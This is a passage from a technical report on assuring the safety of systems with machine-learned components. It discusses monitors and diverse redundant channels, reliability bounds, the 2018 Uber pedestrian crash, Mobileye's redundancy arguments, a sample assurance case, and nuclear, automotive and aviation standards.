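The first half covers missed hazards. F is the rate at which the complex channel fails, m₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting those failures, and c₁ is the cost of missing one. The second half covers needless interventions. m₂ is the probability that the monitor can intervene needlessly, g is the rate at which it does so if it can, and c₂ is the cost each time. M₁ and M₂ are the rates at which parts shared by the two channels, such as sensors, cause missed hazards and needless interventions, respectively.

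The car in the earlier example meets a hazardous demand every 100 hours, and its main channel fails on one in 1,000 of these demands, so F is 10⁻⁵ per hour. If m₁ is 10⁻³, the car misses a hazard at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour, leaving shared parts aside. If m₂ is also 10⁻³ and an imperfect monitor brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the average rate of needless braking is 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 100 times the maximum rate of missed hazards. At these rates, the two risks are equal if a missed hazard does 100 times as much harm as a needless stop.

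Littlewood and Rushby conclude that 10⁻³ may be good enough for m₁, but that m₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ where a needless intervention has serious consequences. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene needlessly, with g around 10⁻³, then about 10⁻³ may be enough for m₂ too.

A monitor can also do harm while working exactly as designed. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset after receiving data that showed the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such a rate physically implausible, so the monitor treated the data as a sign of an electronic fault, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor met its specification, so proving that it did would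 not have prevented the failure.

Efforts to prevent false alarms can make a backup miss real problems. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer controlling fuel transfer was generating the right commands but could not send them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed, so the backup warning depended on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data.

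They recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the assurance case rather than a component's detailed requirements. On the A340, a monitor could have checked whether fuel was properly distributed among the tanks. This check would have warned the pilots much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms, and a false alarm would only have led them to do their usual checks.

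Bloomfield and colleagues met a simpler version of the problem on an experimental self-driving golf cart. Its distance measurements varied from one camera frame to the next, so an object at a safe, fixed distance sometimes registered as too close. A single such error stopped the cart completely, because it could not accelerate again until it had stopped. The proposed remedy, braking only after several consecutive signals, would reduce needless stops but delay necessary ones.

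*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring three things about a monitor for a learned component: how much safer the system is with it than without it (safety gain), how much performance the system loses (availability cost), and how much danger remains. Reporting safety gain and availability cost separately prevents a developer from presenting a monitor as a success when it constantly stops the system.

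### Which channel can be learned

Channel A can be a learned component, because the bound can be calculated from its pfd without explaining how it works. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a statistical guarantee for such components, which is high confidence that the error rate in real use is below some small value. This is enough for A, although it is weaker than a guarantee of no failures, which the paper describes as infeasible in an uncertain environment.

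*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a realistic target for A. It requires a learned detector on a taxiing aircraft to miss a certain type of sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. About 23,000 representative operations without a miss would support that target with 99% confidence. If a simple backup had a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect, the bound for the pair would be 2 × 10⁻⁷ before allowing for common causes.

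The paper calculates the figure for a whole operation from the chance of missing the sign in a single image, assuming the images are independent. But successive images of the same sign are very similar, so a detector that misses it once is likely to miss it again. An assessor should therefore count failures per operation.

Retraining A changes p, so the developer must re-estimate it. But retraining does not affect m, and the bound already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The regression faults described earlier, which could invalidate the claim for an ordinary diverse pair, would therefore not invalidate it here.

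Channel B cannot rely on learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can assure the accuracy of a local model built by learned perception, and a detector with a known error rate is certainly not perfect. The probability m that it is imperfect is therefore 1, so the bound is just p and B adds nothing to the claim. Calling the detector quasi-perfect would require evidence that its pfd is below ε, and for a small ε that takes as much testing as the whole system would.

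If neither channel can be perfect, Littlewood and Povyakalo also suggest assessing the probability that the channels' failures are "not worse than independence" and including it in the calculation. This formalises an informal argument, but the measurements of learned detectors described earlier make a high probability hard to defend.

### Where the conditions hold

Geofencing fits the method well. Engineers can state the guard's rule in a few lines, prove that the software follows it, and check that it is the rule that safety requires. A speed limit on a robot arm is similar. The guard reads the speed of each joint and needs no information about the robot's task.

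Even a simple, fully analysed guard needs correct readings. If the learned pilot and the geofence use the same satellite receiver, a false position can defeat both at once, and no proof about the geofence software reduces that risk. In 2008 an Airbus A330 suffered an in-flight upset near Learmonth, Australia, because of a poor method for filtering out false spikes in sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby mention the case as a warning that processing sensor data can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

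Perfection also depends on the operating environment. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, defines it as never failing in a specific environment. The switching rule in the earlier Simplex example assumed that the car could brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 25 metres. On ice, the same car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 100 metres. The software would still follow its rule exactly, but it would brake far too late. The developer therefore has to keep the car off ice, measure the grip of the road, or assume the worst grip everywhere and accept more needless braking.

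A car's emergency brake fits the method less well than a geofence, because a radar echo is an imperfect sign of an obstacle. Littlewood and Rushby point out that how well a monitored property matches the real event varies from one demand to another, so assessors have to treat the match as a matter of reliability, not perfection. On Bloomfield and colleagues' golf cart, the lidar monitor was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but in laboratory tests it sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there, a problem that had not appeared in simulation.

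A further term in the bound can account for this. Let s be the share of hazardous demands on which the backup's sensor does not reveal the hazard. In the worst case these are all demands that A also fails on, so the system fails on at most

p × m + min(p, s)

of them. With 10⁻³ for p and m and 10⁻⁴ for s, this is about 10⁻⁴, and almost all of it comes from the sensor. Reducing m from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ would improve the total by only about 1%. Once the brake's software is simple and proved, its developers gain much more by adding a different kind of sensor, or by showing that the radar still works on the demands that defeat the learned channel.

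## What has redundancy achieved in self-driving cars?

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 had three kinds of sensor, factory-fitted emergency brakes and a person behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but no layer behind them acted in time.

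### Three kinds of sensor, one track

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Software merged their data into a single label for each object and used the label to predict the object's path. On the night of the crash, the car was driving itself at about 44 mph along a street-lit road. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

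| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
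| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, leaving only one, which was not enough to calculate a direction of travel. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. To predict that a person would cross the road outside a crosswalk, it had to keep labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

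Having different sensors did help the car detect Herzberg early. Radar detected her when she was roughly 110 metres away, but she becomes visible in the forward cameras' recordings only about 2 seconds before impact. The early detection was wasted because every sensor fed the same track, and the car had no second channel that recorded only that something solid was moving steadily towards its lane.

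Bloomfield and Rushby partly blame sensor fusion in general, but the NTSB's record points to a more specific mistake, the loss of the tracking history, which Uber later corrected. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. But engineers can usually fix a case once they know what went wrong, so this is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian.

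### The layers that did not act

Uber's own software could slow the car by no more than 7 m/s², and it had to build up to that rate gradually. If avoiding a collision needed harder braking than these limits allowed, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. If the limited braking still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the crash. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could otherwise trigger extreme manoeuvres.

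Within these limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about two seconds before reaching Herzberg. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when she was about 22 metres away. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than the actual 39 mph.

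The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, sold as City Safety. These worked when a person was driving and switched off automatically when Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. Using this backup during automated driving would have required engineers to redesign the parts that the two systems shared. After the crash, Uber made City Safety available during automated driving, which the NTSB counts as an added layer of redundancy.

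That left the operator to prevent the crash. Fortune reports that, less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car to one. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticised Uber for doing too little about that risk.

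The crash is weak evidence against redundancy in general because two of the possible backups were switched off or held back by design. It also strongly suggests that readers learn little from a list of a car's layers unless the list includes when each layer can act and what it shares with the others.

### What the factory brakes might have done

Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because braking gave her time to get past. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

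These results probably overstate how well the system would have performed. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and detected Herzberg 50 metres away, about half a second before she becomes visible in Uber's recordings, although Volvo's own camera might have seen her sooner than those recordings show. Slowing the car to below 10 mph would also require a reduction of more than 33 mph, but according to the NTSB, City Safety could reduce speed by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian. The system responded to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, which was almost exactly the car's speed when the simulated brakes came on.

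With real sensors, a backup can also act too late. In laboratory tests of their experimental golf cart, Bloomfield and colleagues found from the lidar log that the safety monitor should have stopped the cart much earlier than it did. They had not established the cause.

According to its specifications, City Safety could avoid hitting a vehicle ahead if the difference in speed was no more than 31 mph, and could make the crash less severe at higher speeds. It could also detect cyclists and large animals, but a car travelling at 60 mph could not rely on it to brake for a pedestrian. The American Automobile Association's tests of newer systems, described earlier, found some benefit in rear-end crashes and none in side-on crashes at junctions. Emergency braking is a useful backup in some of the most common crashes, but it is far from sufficient to support a safety claim for the whole car.

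### Mobileye's case for two separate systems

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases its safety argument on redundancy between types of sensor. Its *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one accident caused by the car in 10⁹ hours of driving. Testing that directly would take more than 10⁹ hours, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper therefore proposes three subsystems, based on different technologies, that decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous.

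The paper does not require the subsystems to be fully independent. It assumes only that any two of them fail together at most c times as often as they would by chance. If each has a probability p of missing a danger and the same probability of reporting a false one, the chance that the majority makes either mistake is at most

6cp².

If p is 10⁻⁵ and c is 1, this gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. The paper concludes that each subsystem needs about 10⁵ test examples instead of 10⁹.

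The total stays below 10⁻⁹ only if c is no higher than about 1.7. By the formula given earlier for two channels, that requires a correlation between failures of less than 10⁻⁵. A correlation of 0.01 would make c about 1,000 and raise the bound to 6 × 10⁻⁷.

The paper's reason for expecting a low c is that different sensors make different mistakes. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, which rarely affect cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to report ones that are not there. This is a sensible reason to expect some benefit, but it gives no value for c.

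The later design has two subsystems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar. Each must be able to drive the car alone. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) gives the figures for Intel, which then owned Mobileye. Human drivers cause an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours. A self-driving car that caused one in a million hours would be 20 times better, but a million such cars driving at once would still average one accident an hour. Weast therefore sets a goal of one accident in 10 million hours. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours.

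Weast describes the result as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but 10⁸ divided by 50,000 is 2,000. The multiplication is conservative about timing, because it counts two failures as simultaneous if they happen in the same hour, while many perception failures last only seconds. The risk is in assuming that the two subsystems fail independently. The next table shows what happens if the second subsystem shares some of the first one's failures.

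| Share of failures in common | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independence) | 100 million hours |
| 0.1% | 10 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |
| 20% | 50,000 hours |

To reach the goal, the two subsystems can share no more than one failure in 1,000 (0.1%). If they share one in five, the car is no better than the human drivers in Weast's comparison. In the street recordings described earlier, the lidar detector missed 28% of the nearby objects that the camera detector missed. However, most of those misses would not cause a crash, and Weast counts only failures that could. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) also distinguishes perception errors from collisions, and estimates from German highway data that a car needs a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ to go a million hours between collisions. The 28% is therefore not directly comparable with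 the rates in the table, but it makes 0.1% look ambitious.

### How Mobileye proposes to test the two systems

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of test cars, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. Mobileye expected to validate each subsystem with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. It checks its detectors offline against recordings from customers' cars and uses different algorithms within each subsystem. For example, the camera subsystem can detect a vehicle from its appearance or by comparing the views from several cameras.

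Separate fleets are a good way to test whether each subsystem can drive alone, but they cannot measure how often both would fail in the same situation, because the two kinds of car never meet the same pedestrian at the same moment. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asks, "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?" The phones may well have unrelated software bugs, but a shared condition, such as a tunnel that blocks both signals, can still make them fail together.

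In 2022 Mobileye began driving prototypes that carried both subsystems. Such cars could record failures that the subsystems share, but slowly. If the camera subsystem fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting 100 of its failures would take about a million hours of driving. Even then, 100 failures would be far too few to show that the other subsystem shares less than one in 1,000 of them.

Gottschalk and colleagues criticise the strategy of testing redundant subsystems separately. In their most favourable case, direct proof that a car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion. At their lowest labelling cost, the images would cost about €40 million to label if the subsystems were independent and €29 billion with that correlation.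 They point out that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature. Their experiments, described earlier, do not show what Mobileye's correlation is, but the calculation applies to any developer that tests its subsystems separately.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake, but not when three systems each give a slightly different position for the edge of a lane. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, present a solution with three roles. The primary system predicts where the lane is, the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the fallback makes its own prediction. The car follows the primary if the guardian approves its prediction, and the fallback otherwise. This resembles the doer-checker-fallback designs described earlier.

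Suppose that each system fails with probability ε, independently of the others. The car gets the lane wrong in three cases:

1. The primary is wrong and the guardian approves it, with probability ε².
2. The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is also wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
3. The primary is right, but the guardian wrongly rejects it and the fallback is wrong, also with probability ε²(1 − ε).

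The total probability of failure is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. If ε is one in 1,000, the combination fails about three times in a million. The design therefore extends voting to more kinds of decision, but it still assumes that failures are independent. If just the primary and the guardian shared 1% of their failures, the combination would fail about ten more times in a million.

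Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also argue against feeding all the sensors into one large network. In their mathematical example, two sensors are easy to learn from and the third, which represents the camera, is hard. A network trained on all three soon does well using the easy sensors, which leaves few errors from which to learn to use the hard one, so its error rate stays near ε for a long time. Training a separate system for each sensor and then taking a vote reduces the error rate to around ε². This is a good reason to train the systems separately, although the example assumes that the sensors' errors are independent.

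Mobileye has since said that failure rates are not enough. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a self-driving system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and also to eliminate "unreasonable risk". They want developers to state openly which risks they consider unreasonable. Matching human drivers is a far less strict minimum than the earlier papers' goals of 10⁹ and 10⁷ hours, and it is much easier to check on the road.

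### Other designs and the case for cameras alone

Nvidia's design pairs a learned driving system with a conventional one. When the learned system misses a pedestrian, the conventional system can help only if it has its own perception, as with the guards described earlier.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, of Mobileye, describe Waymo's design as centred on lidar, Tesla's as using only cameras with a single end-to-end network, and Mobileye's as centred on cameras, with other sensors in support. Mobileye competes with Waymo and Tesla, and these descriptions leave out much of the redundancy that each company may have in its software, computers, brakes and steering.

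Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar unnecessary and too expensive, according to SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car project*. Cost affects safety because an expensive system protects only the people who have it. A car with one type of sensor also avoids conflicts between sensors, and the Uber crash shows how badly software can handle several sources of data. Overlapping cameras and different algorithms still provide some redundancy, for example if one lens gets dirty.

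But low sun, darkness or fog can affect all the cameras at once. In the Uber crash, radar and lidar detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before she was visible in the forward camera recordings. Cameras have improved since 2018, so the gap may now be smaller. Mobileye considers cameras essential and says a camera-only system can already be safer than a human driver, but not safe enough for the public to accept.

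### What crash records show about redundancy

Waymo reports that its driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This result reflects the whole service, including its software, maps, maintenance and choice of roads as well as its sensors, so it does not show how much redundancy contributed.

Crash statistics alone can't show how much redundancy has improved safety, however many miles the cars drive. Suppose two cars each have one perception-related crash in a million hours, which happens when the camera and lidar systems fail together. In the first car, the camera system fails once in a million hours and the lidar system fails every time the camera does, so redundancy has achieved nothing. In the second, each system fails once in 10,000 hours, but they share only 1% of their failures, so redundancy has made the car a hundred times safer than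 it would be with one system.

Small fleets cannot even establish the overall risk. Before the fatal crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile test route in Tempe about 50,000 times, but half a million miles without a death is almost no evidence of how often deaths would occur.

We can learn more about the drawbacks of guards from Uber's less serious crashes. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Weast argues that needless braking does not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. The NTSB does not say how many of the test cars had braked needlessly, but the number of rear-end crashes suggests that developers cannot count on the driver behind to keep a safe distance.

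To measure what redundancy contributes, a company would have to record each channel's output separately and count the hazards that only one channel detected. It could then replay those hazards in simulation with one layer switched off, as Terrosi and colleagues did with their monitor. The result would depend on how realistic the simulation was, but it would show whether the backup prevents crashes.

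## How is the argument written down, and what do regulators accept?

An assurance case starts with one claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims, until evidence such as a test result or a proof can support each one directly. Engineers usually draw it as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common format, the boxes contain goals, the strategies for dividing them, the evidence, and the assumptions the goals depend on. A good case also lists the likely defeaters, which are objections that would make a claim fail.

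### A sample case

One example is a driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a hospital site at up to 20 km/h. One learned channel uses cameras to detect obstacles and another uses lidar, and the shuttle brakes if either detects something in its path. As a backup, a radar brake with no learned parts stops the shuttle when it gets too close to anything solid.

The top claim is that, on this site and at this speed, braking failures will cause the shuttle to hit someone or something at most once in a million hours. The figures in the subclaims below are illustrative.

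| Subclaim | Main evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A hazardous demand arises no more than once in 10 hours | Logs of braking on the site | A new entrance sends more people across the route |
| 2. Each learned channel misses no more than 1 demand in 100 | Each channel's misses in a joint test | The correct answers in the test came from one of the channels |
| 3. Both channels miss no more than 1 demand in 1,000 | A joint test of 4,600 demands with no joint miss, and an analysis of common causes | Snow, which never fell during the test, blinds both |
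| 4. The radar brake fails on no more than 1 in 100 of the demands that both channels miss | A proof of the braking logic, and 460 successful tests on scenes that defeat both channels | The radar cannot detect a thin plastic barrier |
| 5. The shuttle makes no more than one needless emergency stop in 100 hours, which passengers can tolerate | 460 hours of ordinary driving without one | Standing passengers fall when it stops |

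Subclaims 1, 3 and 4 together give the top claim:

0.1 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour.

Subclaim 4 concerns only the demands that both channels have missed, so this multiplication does not assume that the layers fail independently. If the developer has 99% confidence in each of the three subclaims, the doubts add up to 3%, which leaves at least 97% confidence in the top claim.

Subclaim 2 helps show whether subclaim 3 is plausible. If two channels each miss 1% of demands and fail independently, both will miss one in 10,000. Subclaim 3 allows one in 1,000, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. The camera and lidar detectors described earlier had a correlation of 0.16 on nearby objects, which here would mean about 1.7 joint misses per 1,000 demands, so the developer has good reason to doubt subclaim 3 until a test supports it.

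Subclaim 5 prevents an easy way of satisfying subclaim 4, which is to make the radar brake so sensitive that it stops for everything.

This case depends heavily on the shuttle's low speed. At 20 km/h, a shuttle that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in under 4 metres, so the radar has to cover only a short stretch of road. A car at motorway speed would have the same tree of claims, but subclaim 4 would be far harder to support.

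### Evidence that the channels differ

Separate tests would not measure joint misses, as with Mobileye's two fleets, so both channels have to receive the same demands at the same time. In a joint test of 4,600 demands, each channel can miss about 30 and the results will still support subclaim 2 with 99% confidence. Subclaim 3 needs about 6,600 demands if the test plan allows one joint miss from the start.

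If each shuttle runs 12 hours a day and encounters one hazardous demand every 10 hours, ten shuttles would take just over a year to encounter 4,600 demands. Testers could go faster by staging demands with dummies and parked obstacles. The next table assumes 100 staged demands a day.

| Limit on joint misses | Demands needed without a joint miss, for 99% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 5 days |
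| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 46 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 15 months |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 126 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 460 million | 12,600 years |

A small company could carry out the testing in the first two rows, and a large company could carry out the testing in the third. Simulation would shorten the testing in the last two rows, but nobody can check that a simulator reproduces the rarest joint failures without observing some of them in real operation.

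Staged demands also have to differ. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires statistical tests to be independent and to follow the mix of demands expected in use. Pushing the same dummy across the same crossing a hundred times therefore counts for much less than a hundred independent demands.

Testers can reduce the number of tests by concentrating on hard conditions. Suppose both channels could fail together only in heavy rain or darkness, which account for 5% of demands. Limiting joint failures to 2% in those conditions would keep the overall rate at 1 in 1,000, and 230 tests would support that limit. But the developer would also have to show that joint misses practically never happen in the other 95% of demands, which is again a strict claim.

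Records of disagreement are easier to collect, because the shuttles log them in normal service. Suppose that over some months both channels report the same 4,500 people in the shuttle's path, the camera channel alone reports another 40, and the lidar channel alone another 45. If the channels miss people independently, the expected number that both missed is 40 × 45 / 4,500, or 0.4. If their misses are correlated, the number could be 5 or 50, and the log would be the same. Disagreements show how often each channel fails alone and in what conditions, but detecting the joint misses requires a third source.

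The radar brake can be that source. Each time it stops the shuttle for a real obstacle that neither channel reported, it records a joint miss. Under subclaims 1 and 3, this should happen no more than once in 10,000 hours, or about 4.4 times a year across the ten shuttles. The developer could set an alarm at ten such stops in a year. If the subclaims were true, chance would trigger it in only about 1.5% of years. The alarm would detect large errors in the argument but often miss small ones. If the real rate were ten times the limit, it would go off within about three months, but if the rate were only double the limit, it would not go off in about six years out of ten.

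In a common cause analysis, engineers look for weaknesses that the two channels share before those weaknesses produce failures. They list everything the channels have in common, such as a power supply, a clock, a map, a supplier of training images or a team of labellers, and then remove each item or explain why it cannot make both channels fail. Even a long list can omit the cause that matters. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using experimental data on correlated failures where possible, and weighing the benefits of diversity against the added complexity and openings for attackers.

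Other indicators work from moment to moment. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which a safety consultancy wrote for ONR, describes three kinds of monitor:

- An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the range for which the developers designed the system. It is easy to build for speed or location but hard for a condition such as "adequate light". Software that detects unfamiliar images depends on the same training data as the detector, and Adelard advises against relying on it heavily.
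- A health monitor watches the learned component's internal state, such as its confidence in an answer. Adelard warns against treating that number as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation.
- A behaviour monitor checks outputs against fixed limits. It is the easiest of the three to assure, but tight limits give up some of the benefit of using AI.

For the shuttle, a rain sensor that reduces the speed limit would be a useful environment monitor. A drop in the detectors' confidence could prompt an investigation, but steady confidence would not be evidence that subclaim 3 is true.

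### What nuclear inspectors credit

Under ONR's guide, the lowest pfd that an operator can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴. Without a robust justification, the claim should be no lower than about 0.3, which credits the system with very little reliability.

ONR considers it an "open question" whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems fail independently enough to multiply their pfds. Where a large release of radioactive material is possible and the plant needs a pfd below 10⁻⁴, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware. Sizewell B needed 10⁻⁷, and the case for reaching it by multiplying the pfds of its two systems, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, relied on one of them being simple hardware. ONR may accept two diverse computer-based systems as a special case, but it then wants an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail,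 along with a study of precedents and current research.

Another ONR limit is directly relevant to using learned layers to reduce demands on a backup. Operators sometimes claim a little risk reduction from each of several ordinary control systems, and these small credits add up to a large one even though their software might fail together. ONR therefore limits the combined credit for such systems to a pfd of about 10⁻¹. If operators want to claim more, inspectors should consider assessing each system as a full safety system.

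These rules do not apply to a hospital shuttle. If they did, the learned pair would receive a credit of 10⁻¹ instead of 10⁻³, and the claimed collision rate would rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. To restore the top claim, the radar brake would need a pfd of 10⁻⁴ on the demands it receives, which is the best that ONR accepts from a single system. Supporting that figure would take about 46,000 successful tests instead of 460. The cap is crude, since a pair that has passed 4,600 joint tests is clearly better than 10⁻¹, but it protects against errors that those tests could miss.

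The learned channels would be difficult to assess as full safety systems. ONR expects both evidence of excellent production and a thorough examination by people independent of the supplier. For any claim below 10⁻³, that examination includes rigorous analysis of the source code. Such analysis can find faults in the program that runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights.

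ONR is also revising the general principles behind the guide. In the consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (ONR, 2026), the possibility of common-cause failure limits a system's reliability, however many redundant parts it has. Using diverse systems can lower the target for each one if the design helps to show that they share no systematic faults. Separately, systems used in normal operation should not place excessive demands on safety systems. This principle is close to the smaller claim that Bloomfield and Rushby make for learned layers, and a developer can meet it without asking for any safety credit. ONR (2026) aimed to publish the final version in December 2026.

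The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, points out that a hidden design defect can also make redundant systems act when nothing is wrong. An analysis of common causes should therefore cover needless stops as well as missed obstacles.

Adelard considers it very unlikely that anyone can build enough confidence in the behaviour of a learned component, so the safety argument has to be mainly about the system around it. The argument can be that a failure of the AI does no harm, that other components prevent the harm, or that the AI removes larger risks than it adds. The shuttle's case uses the second argument. Adelard doubts that a conventional system could take over from the AI, because one that could do the same job would make the AI unnecessary. It expects a person to take over in most cases. The shuttle avoids this problem because its backup only has to stop the vehicle.

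Adelard's view is very close to Bloomfield and Rushby's, but the two are not independent, because Bloomfield was at Adelard when he co-wrote the 2020 report on road vehicles.

Adelard's report is research and does not bind ONR. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) comes closest to a test on real proposals. It describes discussions with nuclear companies about two uses of machine learning to interpret images. The participants found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation. But ONR states that this is not a formal regulatory position, and that there are few examples of AI operating at nuclear sites, particularly in support of safety functions.

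### Standards for cars, aircraft and AI

ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Its 2018 edition lets engineers split a requirement between two elements. A D requirement can become two B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and an ordinary quality requirement with no safety grade. Engineers sometimes remember these splits as addition, with A as 1 and D as 4. The grades describe how rigorous the development must be, so splitting a software requirement does not involve multiplying measured failure rates.

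The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement alone, which BMW's channels could not do. Two learned channels graded B would also need evidence of independence, which is hard to provide given the measured correlations. The split into D and ordinary quality suits the shuttle better. The radar brake would take the whole requirement, as Bloomfield and Rushby would arrange it, and the learned channels would need no safety grade. But the brake would then have to meet the requirement alone, and a pfd of 10⁻² is too high for that.

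ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published a technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, extra methods can fill the gaps for the second, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. The report also discusses redundant and diverse AI components, and conventional functions that supervise AI and keep it within safe limits. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument in addition to the work ISO 26262 requires.

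UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is the closest of these documents to the sample case. Its third edition dates from 2023. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case, but it prescribes no design or acceptable failure rate. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to specific claims in the case. The alarm at ten radar stops a year would be one. A developer could satisfy UL 4600 with many arrangements of channels, so knowing that a product conforms tells a reader little about how much its redundancy achieves.

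European aviation guidance gives more weight to the learned component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and a formal proposal in November 2025. The concept paper introduces "learning assurance", a set of checks on data, training and the finished model. If some risk remains, developers can monitor the output and switch to a traditional backup. The paper covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, and leaves more advanced automation for later.

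ASTM F3269-21, the 2021 edition of the aviation standard for assured monitors, follows the same pattern as Simplex. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch and a recovery function, so nobody has to verify the complex function.

None of these standards quantifies the benefit of using two diverse learned channels. A developer who wants credit for that benefit has to measure it and persuade an assessor.

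### Credit for the learned component itself

Some methods aim to justify trust in the machine learning component directly. The best known is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a GSN template that the developer fills in with evidence, and the completed templates together form a safety case for one component. AMLAS is designed for conventional supervised learning and mostly excludes language models.

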